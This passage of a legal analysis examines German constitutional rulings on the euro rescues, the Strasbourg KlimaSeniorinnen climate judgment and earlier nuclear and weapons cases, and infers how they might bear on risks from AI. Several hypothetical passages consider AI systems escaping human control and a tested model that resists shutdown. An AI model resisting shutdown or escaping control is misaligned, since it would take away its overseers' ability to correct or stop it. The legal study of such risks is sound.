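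In the final judgment, the judges examined whether the other members could outvote Germany. Important decisions needed unanimity or at least 80 percent of the votes, and the other members together held less than 73 percent. But a country that failed to pay on time would lose its vote until it paid, and the shortest deadline was seven days. The judges therefore required parliament to arrange its budget so that Germany could always pay in time. They accepted the treaty's lack of an exit clause because the most Germany could lose was fixed, so the treaty did not start an irreversible process.

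### When an outside body takes more power

The bond case concerned the European Central Bank, which Germany does not control. In September 2012 the bank announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of struggling euro countries, with no limit set in advance. Thousands of Germans objected that this exceeded the bank's powers and put the German budget at risk.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) could not hear a complaint against the bank, because the bank is not a German authority, but it could hear the complaint that the German government had done nothing about the bank's actions. If an EU body seriously exceeds the powers Germany has transferred to it, the government and parliament have a duty to react, and voters can enforce that duty in court.

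By the time of the judgment, the bank had not bought any bonds under the programme. The judges heard the complaints anyway because the announcement alone had moved the markets, the bank could start buying at very short notice, and the consequences might be irreversible. Five years later, the climate judges showed the same willingness to act early.

The complainants lost again. The Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled the programme lawful in 2015, and the German judges accepted that ruling on conditions. Germany's central bank could take part only if, among other things, the purchases were limited in volume from the start and the bank did not announce them beforehand.

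### Does the doctrine stretch the right to vote too far?

Many German constitutional lawyers object to letting any citizen use the right to vote to bring questions about the structure of the state before the court. The 2011 judgment lists ten such critics, among them Tomuschat and Bryde, who wrote after the Maastricht ruling, and Schönberger and Nettesheim, who wrote after a similar 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty. One of the eight judges in 2011 thought that the court should not have heard the complaints.

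It is also odd that the court was defending the Bundestag's powers when the Bundestag itself had voted for the rescues and sent lawyers, including Nettesheim, to argue that the complaints should fail.

The Federal Constitutional Court replied that citizens have a claim to democracy, ultimately rooted in human dignity, and that this claim would be worthless if parliament could permanently give away the core of political self-determination. The judges held that limiting what parliament may give away preserves parliament's powers. This answer seems right for the extreme case, in which a majority abolishes the power of all later majorities. It is less convincing for a large but capped guarantee, where judges can easily end up supervising ordinary policy.

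Wendel (2014), in *Exceeding Judicial Competence in the Name of Democracy*, also objected to the bond case, criticising the court's "self-proclaimed right" to have the last word on whether an EU institution has exceeded its powers.

The doctrine is already controversial when a treaty spells out the transfer of power, so judges may not want to extend it to software in a claim about AI.

### Giving decisions away to AI systems

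The euro rulings do not deal with AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The clearest violation would be a statute that let an AI system set taxes and spending and removed parliament's power to overrule it. A treaty that put such a system in charge of several countries' joint defence, with no veto and no right to withdraw, would be nearly as clear a violation, though governments are unlikely to adopt either measure openly.

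A vague authorisation is more likely, such as a statute that lets ministries hand "suitable decisions" to automated systems without naming the decisions, setting a time limit or requiring reports. Parliament could not know what it had agreed to. The judges objected to imprecise authorisations for this reason, but they were discussing the budget, and a statute covering only minor decisions, such as parking permits, would hardly touch the core of democracy.

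The hardest case would be one in which parliament kept all its legal powers. Over twenty years, the tax offices, the army and the electricity grid might come to depend on AI systems that nobody could replace, while the officials who once did the work retired. A later parliament could still vote to switch the systems off, but pensions and electricity would stop. The words "or de facto" seem to cover this. A claimant would still struggle to identify which decision had given the power away, since each contract might look harmless by itself.

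Most official uses of AI would easily pass this test. If a program sorts benefit claims and the ministry can drop it next year, a future parliament has lost no power. The judges even refused to review how the Bundestag divides decisions on the rescue fund between its full assembly and its budget committee.

The ESM judgment suggests that a state would need the power to shut down an AI system before entrusting it with anything important. Germany could join the ESM without an exit clause because its losses were capped. Nobody can cap what a state might lose to a system that escapes its control, so the power to shut the system down would have to provide that protection instead. That power would also have to work in an emergency. The judges worried that Germany might lose its vote in the middle of a financial crisis, and a shutdown procedure that fails once the system starts to misbehave has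 the same flaw.

The right to vote would be the most directly affected. The right to take part in public affairs under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would also be affected, although the Covenant's text does not settle how much power an elected body must keep. In the German rulings, self-determination means the political self-determination of citizens, which the right to vote protects and each voter can defend in court. The Covenant also recognises a right of self-determination, but it belongs to peoples, so an individual would find it harder to use.

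On this reasoning, loss of control is a harm in itself. A claimant would not have to show that anyone would die or even become poorer. She would also not have to be worse off than other voters, since they all hold the same right. Article 38 sets the voting age at 18, so she would probably have to be an adult. The teenagers who won the climate case might therefore be unable to bring this claim.

Her evidence would need to focus on how the arrangement was designed more than on the odds of disaster. If she argued that an AI system had a ten percent chance of escaping human control, and parliament had concluded that the risk was negligible, the judges would probably defer to parliament, as they did on the risk that Germany would have to pay. She would do better to show that the law required no consent, set no limits and provided no way to reverse the arrangement.

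This reasoning depends on the state giving power away. In the euro cases, German authorities transferred money or powers to other public bodies, or failed to react when one of those bodies exceeded its powers. Private companies can build advanced AI without any transfer of public power. If one of their systems escaped control, it would take power that nobody had given it. The duty to react in the bond case does not easily cover this situation, because it comes from Germany's responsibility for powers it has transferred to the European Union.

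The 2011 case also shows how a complaint about private firms might end. Gauweiler objected that the government had failed to act against speculators betting against the euro. The judges would not hear this complaint, because a citizen can challenge a failure to legislate only if the constitution contains an express mandate that essentially defines what the legislature must do, and they saw no comparable basis for a duty to act against speculators. The Basic Law has no express mandate to regulate AI companies either. A claimant could still rely on the duty to protect life, but that duty does not protect self-government, and courts review the legislature leniently under it, as they did when they rejected the health claim in *Neubauer*.

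The doctrine may be more useful to a parliament that wants to act. If the Bundestag banned AI systems that people cannot shut down, and wrote the ban into the constitution so that later majorities could not easily repeal it, opponents might call this undemocratic. Parliament could answer, following the reasoning on the debt brake, that it is giving up some of its freedom now so that its successors can still make decisions.

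## KlimaSeniorinnen: present duties against future harm

*Neubauer* was based on restrictions that the German state would later impose, and the euro rulings on powers that it was giving away. The usual worry about AI is instead that private companies are creating a danger and the state does too little to stop them. In *Neubauer*, the judges rejected a complaint of that kind when they ruled on the rights to life and health. Three years later, a similar complaint succeeded at the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), application 53600/20.

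### Who sued, and what failed in Switzerland

The KlimaSeniorinnen ("climate seniors") are an association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. Four members born between 1931 and 1942 applied alongside it and described how heatwaves affected them. One had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. Another, who had heart trouble, spent the hottest days indoors with the blinds down, and said that the temperature determined how she lived from May to September. The oldest of the four died during the proceedings, and her son continued the case in her place.

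In November 2016 the women asked the Swiss government and three federal authorities to cut domestic emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 and 50 percent below by 2030. The environment department refused to consider the request because the request concerned general rules, not the women's own legal position. In 2018 the Federal Administrative Court agreed, reasoning that climate change harms everyone in some way and that older women were not close enough to the matter to stand out from the general public. In 2020 the Federal Supreme Court added that the world still had some time before warming passed the Paris limit, so the threat to the women's rights was not yet intense enough. It suggested that they pursue their aims through politics. None of these bodies examined whether Swiss climate policy was adequate.

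The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the Strasbourg court's most important cases, ruled on 9 April 2024. By sixteen votes to one, it held that Switzerland had breached Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. It held unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court, in breach of Article 6. It rejected all of the four women's own complaints, unanimously on the right to life and private life, and by sixteen votes to one on access to a court.

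### Establishing the danger

Earlier environmental cases in Strasbourg usually concerned one source of pollution and the people who lived near it. In paragraphs 415 to 419 the judges explained why climate change is different. Emissions come from a great many sources, including ordinary activities such as farming and heating. Carbon dioxide is not poisonous at normal concentrations, and it does its damage through a long chain of effects that crosses borders. The judges therefore developed a "tailored approach" instead of copying the older case law (paragraph 422). Anyone applying the judgment to AI has to ask which of its rules depend on these features of climate change.

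The judges relied on the IPCC for the science, as the German court had. They trusted its reports because of its rigorous method, its review process and its procedure for correcting errors (paragraph 429). States had based their own international commitments on its findings, and neither Switzerland nor the eight intervening governments disputed them, so the judges never had to choose between rival experts on whether the danger was real. In paragraph 436 they therefore took it as a fact that climate change seriously threatens human rights now and in the future, and that states know this and can act.

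### Causation without certainty

The judges separated four causal links (paragraph 425). The first is between emissions and climate change, which is a matter for science. The second is between climate change and effects on human rights in general. The third is between harm to a particular person and something the state did or failed to do. The fourth concerns how much of the blame belongs to one state when nearly every state contributes.

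On the fourth point, Switzerland argued that its contribution was small. The applicants themselves put its share of cumulative world emissions at 0.18 percent. A strict test would have required them to prove that they would have escaped harm without Switzerland's failings, which nobody could prove about a heatwave in Geneva.

In paragraph 444 the European Court of Human Rights rejected that test. It is enough that the authorities failed to take reasonable steps that offered "a real prospect of altering the outcome" or of reducing the harm. The court had used this real-prospect test before, including in a 2014 judgment about a teacher's sexual abuse of a pupil in an Irish school. A proper complaints system might well have stopped the teacher, whereas Swiss emission cuts alone would not noticeably lower summer temperatures in Switzerland.

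The judges filled that gap by holding that each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot escape it by pointing to other states (paragraphs 442 and 443). They based this partly on the climate treaties, which divide the work according to each state's capabilities, and partly on the general law on harm that several states cause together. In effect, they asked whether Switzerland had done its part to reduce a shared risk. This seems reasonable, since otherwise no state would be held responsible for damage that many states cause in small amounts. But it makes the connection between Switzerland's omission and any particular woman very weak.

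In submissions on causation before the judgment, a group from the University of Bern told the court that a state's duty depends on how far anyone can reduce the risk, and that the test should be whether the state contributes its fair share. Germanwatch, Greenpeace Germany and Scientists for Future listed seven aspects of causality and argued that a contribution of any size should count. They also pointed to the German idea of preventing future interference. The judges did not adopt that idea, but they cited *Neubauer* approvingly for the narrower point that a country can calculate a national carbon budget (paragraph 571).

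Judge Tim Eicke, the only judge to dissent, thought any causal connection was "plainly too remote" for the right to life to apply. His objection is strongest for a small country, whose failure to act changes the temperature least. It is weaker if the duty is to reduce a risk, because small reductions by many states add up.

### Individual victims and associations

The victim-status requirement bars an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the public at large. The rule is hard to apply to climate change, which affects almost everyone. If the court admitted everyone at risk, people could use it to reopen any government's climate policy, but too strict a test would let even obvious government failures escape review (paragraph 484).

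In paragraph 487, the judges set two conditions for individual applicants, with an "especially high" threshold for meeting them. The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change, and she must have a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

None of the four women met the threshold for victim status. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough (paragraph 531). The judges accepted that heatwaves had made the women's lives worse, but they saw no critical medical condition that Swiss adaptation measures or the women's own precautions could not relieve. One applicant had asthma but had never consulted a doctor about the heat. By this standard, very few people in Europe will qualify as victims.

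The application of Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe on the northern French coast, failed on a simpler ground. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber Decision Careme v. France inadmissible* (2024), he had no relevant links with the town and no longer lived in France, so he could not claim to be a victim, either as a citizen or as a former resident.

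Associations can bring a case more easily than individuals. Under paragraph 502, an association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there, and its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there. It must also be genuinely qualified and representative, which the court judges by factors such as its membership, activities and transparency. It does not have to show that the people it speaks for would qualify as victims themselves. The KlimaSeniorinnen could therefore win a case about harm to their members even though the court turned away the four members who had applied individually.

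The judges justified this route by noting that climate cases are complicated and expensive and affect many people. They also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to the courts. They added that an association may be one of the few ways for people with the least say in politics to be heard (paragraph 489).

### What the state owes

The judges read Article 8 as including a right to effective state protection against serious harm from climate change to a person's life, health, well-being or quality of life (paragraph 519). The applicants also relied on Article 2, the right to life, which requires a "real and imminent" risk. The judges were willing to read that phrase less strictly where harm may become inevitable and irreversible (paragraph 513). But they doubted that Switzerland's failings had been life-threatening enough for Article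 2 to apply, and decided the case under Article 8 alone.

A state's primary duty is to adopt rules capable of limiting climate change, including its future and possibly irreversible effects, and to apply them in practice (paragraph 545). How strictly the court checks this depends on the margin of appreciation, the freedom it leaves to states. The court gives states little freedom over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, because the threat is grave and they have already committed themselves to carbon neutrality, but wide freedom over the means (paragraph 543). A government may therefore choose between, say, a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating.

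Paragraph 550 lists what the court will look for:

- a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions
- intermediate targets that can, in principle, meet the overall goal in time
- evidence that the state is complying with its targets
- regular updates based on the best available evidence
- timely and consistent action in making and carrying out the laws.

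One shortcoming does not automatically breach the Convention, because the judges assess the state's measures as a whole. The state must also help people adapt to the most serious consequences of climate change. It must publish important information it holds, including the conclusions of relevant studies, and give the public a way to have its views considered (paragraphs 552 and 554).

Switzerland did badly on this list. In 2009 its government reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, yet the law required a cut of only 20 percent. Average emissions between 2013 and 2020 were only about 11 percent below 1990. In June 2021 voters rejected a new law in a referendum, and parliament passed a stopgap that ended in 2024. In 2023 voters approved another law, but it set intermediate targets only from 2031. When the judges decided the case in February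 2024, Switzerland had no binding rules for 2025 to 2030.

Switzerland had no carbon budget either. The government said there was no established method for calculating one, but this did not convince the judges (paragraph 570). The association estimated that, if every person in the world had an equal share of emissions from 2020, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Even with its planned cuts, it would use up that amount by about 2034. The judges mentioned the estimate but did not order Switzerland to keep within it. As in *Neubauer*, they mainly condemned a gap in planning.

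### Generations and short-term politics

Older women brought this case, but the judges also considered the young and the unborn. Paragraph 420 keeps to the rule that the Convention protects people who are alive and within a state's jurisdiction. The judges nevertheless observed that future generations will probably bear a growing burden from today's failures and cannot take part in today's decisions. Short-term interests may therefore prevail over urgently needed policies, and the judges treated this risk as an additional justification for allowing courts to review climate policy.

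The argument is that judges normally defer to parliament because voters can replace it, but people who are too young to vote or not yet born cannot do so. In paragraph 412, the judges said that courts cannot substitute for the legislature and the executive on climate policy, although democracy also means more than the will of the majority.

The concern about later burdens also influenced the duties. In paragraph 549 the judges required immediate action and intermediate targets to avoid "a disproportionate burden on future generations". The German judges had based a similar demand on how much freedom people would have left after 2030. The Strasbourg judges based theirs on the harm climate change does, so they did not need to predict state restrictions.

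In paragraph 421, the judges wrote that climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" in the longer term. They added that fighting it still involves conflicts in the short term, and that weighing these belongs to the democratic process, supervised by the courts. So even a danger to all of humanity leaves the decision with parliament. A lawyer who argued that extinction outweighs everything else would have to overcome this passage.

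### Judge Eicke's dissent

Eicke, the British judge, accepted that climate change is urgent, but he thought the majority had invented a right that is not in the Convention. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, had repeatedly called for a protocol on a healthy environment, but the member states had not adopted one. In his view, the judges could not use interpretation to add a right that the states had deliberately left out.

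He also objected to the association's standing. The Convention allows organisations to apply if they claim to be victims themselves, but the majority did not require even one of this association's members to qualify as a victim. Eicke considered this the *actio popularis* the majority said it was avoiding. He could have accepted an exception if no individual could ever meet the test for victim status, but the majority had rejected the four women's complaints for lack of evidence, which implied that someone with better evidence might succeed.

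Eicke's most practical objection was that he doubted the court had the expertise to judge whether a state keeps its targets up to date with the best evidence. Switzerland's latest report under the climate treaties ran to 297 pages, and 21 specialists had reviewed its previous emissions submission. The court has no comparable staff. He also feared that litigation would distract governments from addressing climate change.

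Eicke's objection about expertise weakens this judgment less than it would weaken later ones. The court did not need specialist knowledge to see that Switzerland had no targets for 2025 to 2030. A complete but unambitious plan would be much harder to judge, and the court would have to either defer to the government or do the technical work that Eicke thought it could not do. His point about the text of the Convention is harder to answer. The majority replied that the Convention is a "living instrument", to be read in the light of present conditions, but that principle does not settle how far interpretation can go.

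Judge Eicke concluded that the majority had "tried to run before it could walk", and he would have limited the ruling to access to a court. He joined the other judges in finding a violation of Article 6 because the Swiss courts had refused to hear an arguable claim, but he thought the four women should have won on this point along with the association.

### Putting the judgment into effect

Because the subject is complex, the European Court of Human Rights left the choice of measures to the Swiss authorities (paragraph 657). The judgment is final, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, supervises how Switzerland carries it out, as the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* explains. Eicke pointed out that the court had just imposed new duties on these same member states.

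In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Swiss climate policy already met the judgment's requirements and that they saw no reason to do more. The government took a similar view that August and criticised the court's broad reading of the Convention. A revised CO2 Act came into force in January 2025 and filled the gap in legislation up to 2030.

The Committee of Ministers did not treat the case as settled. It adopted a decision on 6 March 2025 and asked Switzerland for more information, including on how the country quantifies its emissions limits. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* draws on that decision. The committee cannot write a Swiss law or set a carbon budget itself, and its influence depends largely on a state's wish to be seen to comply.

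### Harm that crosses borders

According to Verfassungsblog's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), six young people from Portugal tried to sue 33 countries, arguing that these countries' emissions caused heatwaves and wildfires that violated the young people's rights, including the rights to life and to private life. The court ruled on their case on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

Article 1 of the Convention obliges states to secure the rights of people within their jurisdiction, which mostly means people on their territory. The applicants lived in Portugal, so Portugal had to answer for any breach of their rights attributable to it, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). They argued that climate change involved exceptional circumstances that should also bring them within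 the jurisdiction of the other 32 states, but the judges found no grounds for this. The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone through the Portuguese courts (Climate Litigation Database, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States*).

As an exception, the court may hold a state responsible for people abroad if the state controls the territory where they live, for example through military occupation, or if its agents hold them in custody. Emitting gases that eventually harm them does not fall within these exceptions.

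Applied to AI, this rule would stop most claims across borders. Suppose people lose control of a system built by a company in one European country, and it shuts down hospitals in Lisbon. The patients are not on the first country's territory or in its custody. They could complain that Portugal had failed to protect them, but Portugal may never have had power over the company. If the system were built in the United States or China, the patients could not bring a claim against that country under the Convention, since neither is a party to it.

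Under this rule, residents of the country where a company builds the system are much better claimants than foreigners who face the same danger. The residents are within that country's jurisdiction, so they can complain about the danger to themselves. If they won, the resulting safety rules would also protect the patients in Lisbon.

### A hypothetical application about AI

Suppose an association with a few thousand members sues a European state where a company trains some of the world's most capable AI systems. The state requires no licence and no independent testing, and it has no plan for a loss of control. No court has decided such a case, so the following is inference from the climate judgment.

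The association would first have to use the national courts, which might turn it away as the Swiss courts did the KlimaSeniorinnen. In Strasbourg, its members could hardly qualify as individual victims. They could show a pressing need for protection, since personal precautions would not protect them from extinction. But they would be no more exposed than anyone else, and the court considers whether a risk is localised or general (paragraph 488). Outside climate cases, someone who fears a future violation must produce reasonable and convincing evidence that it is likely to affect her personally, and conjecture is not enough (paragraph 470).

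An association could easily meet the formal conditions for bringing an AI case. It could register, commit itself in its statutes to defending human rights against dangers from AI, publish its accounts and recruit members. It is less certain that the court would open this route for AI. The judges created it for the "specific context" of climate change, and relied on the Aarhus Convention and on a treaty that calls climate change a common concern of humankind. Neither treaty is about AI. Some of their other reasons would also apply to AI, since a case would be technical and expensive and the harm could be irreversible. A court that wanted to extend the rule could do so on those grounds, but a more cautious court could easily distinguish the cases.

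The association might be better placed on causation than the KlimaSeniorinnen in one respect, because a company that trains advanced AI is an identifiable source of danger, more like a chemical plant than like the world's cars and boilers. The association might therefore not need the special climate rules. Under the court's older case law, states must already regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities (paragraph 538). However, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case in 1997 because they could not show an imminent danger. A government that can refuse an AI company a licence has a real prospect of preventing harm from that company, whereas Switzerland had no such direct power over the climate.

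The government would probably reply that a company elsewhere will build the same system a few months later. This objection is more serious than the Swiss one because each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids reduces warming slightly, even if other countries carry on. With AI, one uncontrolled system might be enough for a catastrophe, so if nine out of ten countries are careful, the danger does not necessarily fall by nine-tenths. The association could answer that a delay also reduces the risk if researchers use the time to develop safeguards, and that the court does not let a state excuse itself by pointing to other states. But the court's rule rests partly on climate treaties that divide responsibility among states, and AI has no equivalent. A state without any leading AI company would have an even better defence, because it could do little beyond restricting how people use the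 systems and pressing for a treaty.

All of this assumes that the danger is real. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* no government contested the science, but in an AI case a government could contest the first step in the causal argument, that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Much of the case would then depend on how strong the warnings are as evidence.

If the association got that far, the state would have to do a great deal to satisfy the list in paragraph 550. The nearest counterpart to a carbon budget might be a maximum acceptable probability of losing control of AI, but nobody can yet measure that probability reliably. It would be more workable to define capability levels and forbid companies to go beyond each one until they had shown that specified safeguards work. Those levels would also serve as the intermediate targets. Independent tests and incident reports could provide evidence of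 compliance. The duty to keep targets up to date would be much heavier than for the climate, because a list of dangerous capabilities can become outdated within months. The duty to adapt would mean preparing for failure, for instance by making sure hospitals and power grids can run without the AI systems.

The European Court of Human Rights would probably not impose this whole list. It limited states' freedom to set climate goals because they had already agreed on carbon neutrality, but they have accepted no comparable limit on the risk of losing control over AI. Without one, a government would have wide discretion over aims as well as means. A government in the European Union could also point to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The KlimaSeniorinnen could show that Switzerland had missed its own target,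 whereas the AI association would first have to persuade the court to set one.

The duties about information look more promising. The public is entitled to the conclusions of studies that allow people to assess a risk they face. If a government institute tested a model, found that it resisted shutdown and kept the result secret, the association could object without proving how likely extinction is. The government would cite security and trade secrets, and might be allowed to withhold the technical details, but it would struggle to justify complete silence.

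The outcome would also depend on which harm the association described. Extinction clearly affects life and health, although a danger expected in twenty years might still be too distant for Article 2. Loss of control over AI fits the new right under Article 8 only where it harms people's health, well-being or quality of life. Otherwise the association would have to argue that self-government is part of a person's quality of life, which the Court did not hold in the climate judgment.

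The ruling on access to a court may be the easiest part to use. The judges held that a danger need not be strictly imminent if it is real and highly probable unless the state acts (paragraph 614). An association could try to rely on this if a regulator failed to enforce safety tests that the law already required and the national courts refused to hear the complaint. It would be difficult to show that extinction is highly probable, though it might not be for lesser harms that the same tests are meant to prevent. The association would also need an existing law to enforce, since Article 6 gives nobody the right to make parliament pass one (paragraph 609).

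## Nuclear technology, weapons and gene technology in rights law

Long before the climate cases, people who feared reactor accidents, nuclear war and poison gas asked courts to treat those dangers as violations of their rights. Nearly all of them lost. In one respect their cases are a closer analogy for existential AI risk than the climate cases are, because they concerned a single disaster that might never happen, whereas the planet was already warming when the climate judges ruled.

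### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Such reactors can produce more plutonium than they consume. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. In August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster concluded that the Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed authorities to license fast breeders, according to the abstract *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*. The court thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the constitutional court.

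In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament may decide whether Germany uses nuclear energy, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But it held that parliament had already made this decision in the Atomic Energy Act and did not also have to declare that it accepted the particular risks of breeder reactors.

The Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the operator takes every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges compared this with two weaker standards. Generally recognised technical rules are those that most practising engineers accept, and they lag behind new developments. The state of the art does not depend on general acceptance. The Act goes further than both because it requires precautions to keep up with science. According to the full German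 judgment, the authority must therefore refuse the licence if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible.

No plant is perfectly safe, so the judges also had to decide how much danger people must accept. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be. The court also says that damage must appear practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. Any danger that remains is residual risk, which stems from the limits of human knowledge. All citizens have to bear it, because demanding absolute certainty would rule out almost any use of technology. A known fault that might melt the reactor core would hardly count as residual risk, even if a meltdown were unlikely.

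The Federal Constitutional Court thought that only the future would show whether breeder reactors were useful or harmful. Until then, the assessment was up to parliament and the government, because there were no legal criteria a court could use to make it. In return, the court required all branches of the state to make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. If the dangers became probable, parliament would have to act again. The weakness of this duty is that the politicians themselves judge whether the dangers have become probable.

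The judges were also reassured because Kalkar was only a prototype, and Parliament would not decide on the industrial use of breeders until the 1990s at the earliest. A Bundestag inquiry later could not agree on whether to start the reactor, and its interim report, *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), contains a separate minority recommendation. Marth, in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history published by the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, records that the builders finished the plant in 1985 despite repeated political intervention. But North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party had turned against nuclear energy, and the reactor never went into operation.

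### Missiles and nerve gas

*Kalkar* is the source of the idea in *Neubauer* that a law can conflict with the constitution by endangering rights as it takes effect. Five years after *Kalkar*, complainants tried to use that idea against nuclear missiles.

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe. Germany was to host all the Pershings and 96 of the cruise missiles. The complainants argued that this endangered their lives, because the Soviet Union might attack the missile sites first in a crisis, or launch a "counterstrike" by mistake after a technical failure. They lost in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983).

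The judges accepted that endangering a right can sometimes amount to violating it, though they had never fully defined when. Scientists could at least examine the main sources of risk in the reactor cases, but a court had no reliable way to estimate how much the missiles increased the danger of a Soviet attack, which depended on world politics and on decisions in Moscow.

The Federal Constitutional Court added that, even if the missiles increased the danger, Germany would not be responsible for it. The constitution generally does not hold Germany responsible for events fundamentally shaped by the will of an independent foreign state. The judges applied this even to an accidental launch, because the Soviet Union would have chosen to rely on a faulty system.

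This is hard to reconcile with *Neubauer*, in which Germany could not excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere. One difference is that German emissions warm the planet whatever other countries do, whereas the feared attack on the missile sites required a Soviet decision or error.

Four years later, in *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on American nerve gas stored in Germany at sites the government kept secret. The complainants lived and worked between 2 and 33 kilometres from suspected depots, which they believed held at least 1,000 tons of sarin and VX. The court did not require them to prove that there was gas nearby, because the secrecy would then have barred them from court.

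The complainants still lost, by seven votes to one. The test for a breach of the duty to protect is lenient towards the state, and they could not show a breach. The health claim in *Neubauer* failed the same test 34 years later. The complainants in the weapons case had not argued that the danger was uncontrollable, and they could not name any incident in which the weapons had put the German population at risk.

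The judges said that even a rather remote probability of harm as grave as a release of nerve gas is enough to require precautions. But they were interpreting a pollution statute, and they let the state impose more risk on people for military installations than for civilian ones. They also thought storing the weapons raised simpler safety questions than running a nuclear power station, because the hazard was "passive" and armies had decades of experience with it.

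Judge Mahrenholz dissented because the German authorities had no disaster plan of their own. The federal government knew where the gas was but had not told the states, which were responsible for disaster control. If the wind carried a cloud towards Mannheim, it would be too late to start handing out gas masks or explaining the treatment to doctors. He pointed out that people had thought the precautions at Seveso, Chernobyl and Basel were sufficient until the disasters exposed the gaps.

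Complaints about weapons still fail at an early stage. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled a challenge to German arms exports to Israel inadmissible in *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Genehmigungen für die Ausfuhr von Rüstungsgütern nach Israel* (2026). The lower courts had found no concrete duty to protect, and the complaint did not adequately explain why that finding denied effective access to justice.

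### The neighbours of two Swiss power stations

Ten people living four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station, in the canton of Bern, objected when its operator applied in 1990 for an unlimited licence and a 10 percent increase in production. They said the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government dismissed the objections and extended the licence to the end of 2002. Swiss law gave the neighbours no appeal to a court, so they complained to Strasbourg under Article 6 of the European Convention.

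In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the judges accepted the neighbours of a nuclear power station as victims and agreed that Swiss law gave them a right to protection from nuclear risks. But Article 6 applies only if the disputed decision directly determines a person's right. The judges held by twelve votes to eight that this decision did not, because the neighbours had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and "above all, imminent" (paragraph 40).

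Judge Pettiti, joined by six other dissenters, asked whether local people had to suffer radiation before they could go to court. The authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people living close to the plant, which suggests that these residents faced a particular danger. Pettiti also objected that the neighbours had never had the chance to prove the danger in court, which was what they were asking for.

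People living near another Swiss plant, Beznau II, tried again with a newer expert report. The Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt criticised the plant's emergency power supply and found that its back-up components were not properly separated or protected from fire. In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the residents argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a serious risk should be enough to get a hearing, even if closing the plant required proof of an immediate danger.

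The judges rejected this by twelve votes to five. They placed more weight on the Swiss safety authorities and on visiting international experts, who had mostly praised the plant. They also noted that many of the objections applied to nuclear energy in general, and said that each state should decide through its democratic processes how to regulate it (paragraph 54).

The dissenters thought it virtually impossible to prove an imminent danger from an inherently dangerous plant, since nobody had foreseen past disasters. This objection is strong, because if neighbours can sue only once an accident is imminent, a court will rarely have time to prevent it. The European Court of Human Rights later relaxed the imminence requirement in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where the harm was real and highly probable unless the state acted. Neither group of Swiss neighbours had shown that an accident was highly probable.

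### Complaints to the Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, was just as strict. In *EW v Netherlands* (1993), Dutch citizens complained about a plan to station cruise missiles at Woensdrecht, which they feared would become a target. The missiles never arrived because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish them. The committee found that neither the preparations nor the nuclear weapons already in the country had posed an imminent threat to the complainants' lives. In a later case about a man convicted after protesting against the missiles, the committee recalled that its complaints procedure was not designed for public debate on issues such as disarmament.

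Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived in Tahiti, complained about French nuclear tests under the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. They feared that radiation would reach them through the air and the food chain, and that further explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. The committee refused to ask France to wait, and France carried out six tests before the committee decided the case.

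In the Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the complainants had to show that France had already impaired their rights or that there was a real threat that it would. France said that levels of radioactive caesium in Polynesia were a third of those in France itself. The complainants' lawyer replied that cancers can take 10 to 30 years to appear. The committee found that the complainants had not substantiated their claim to be victims.

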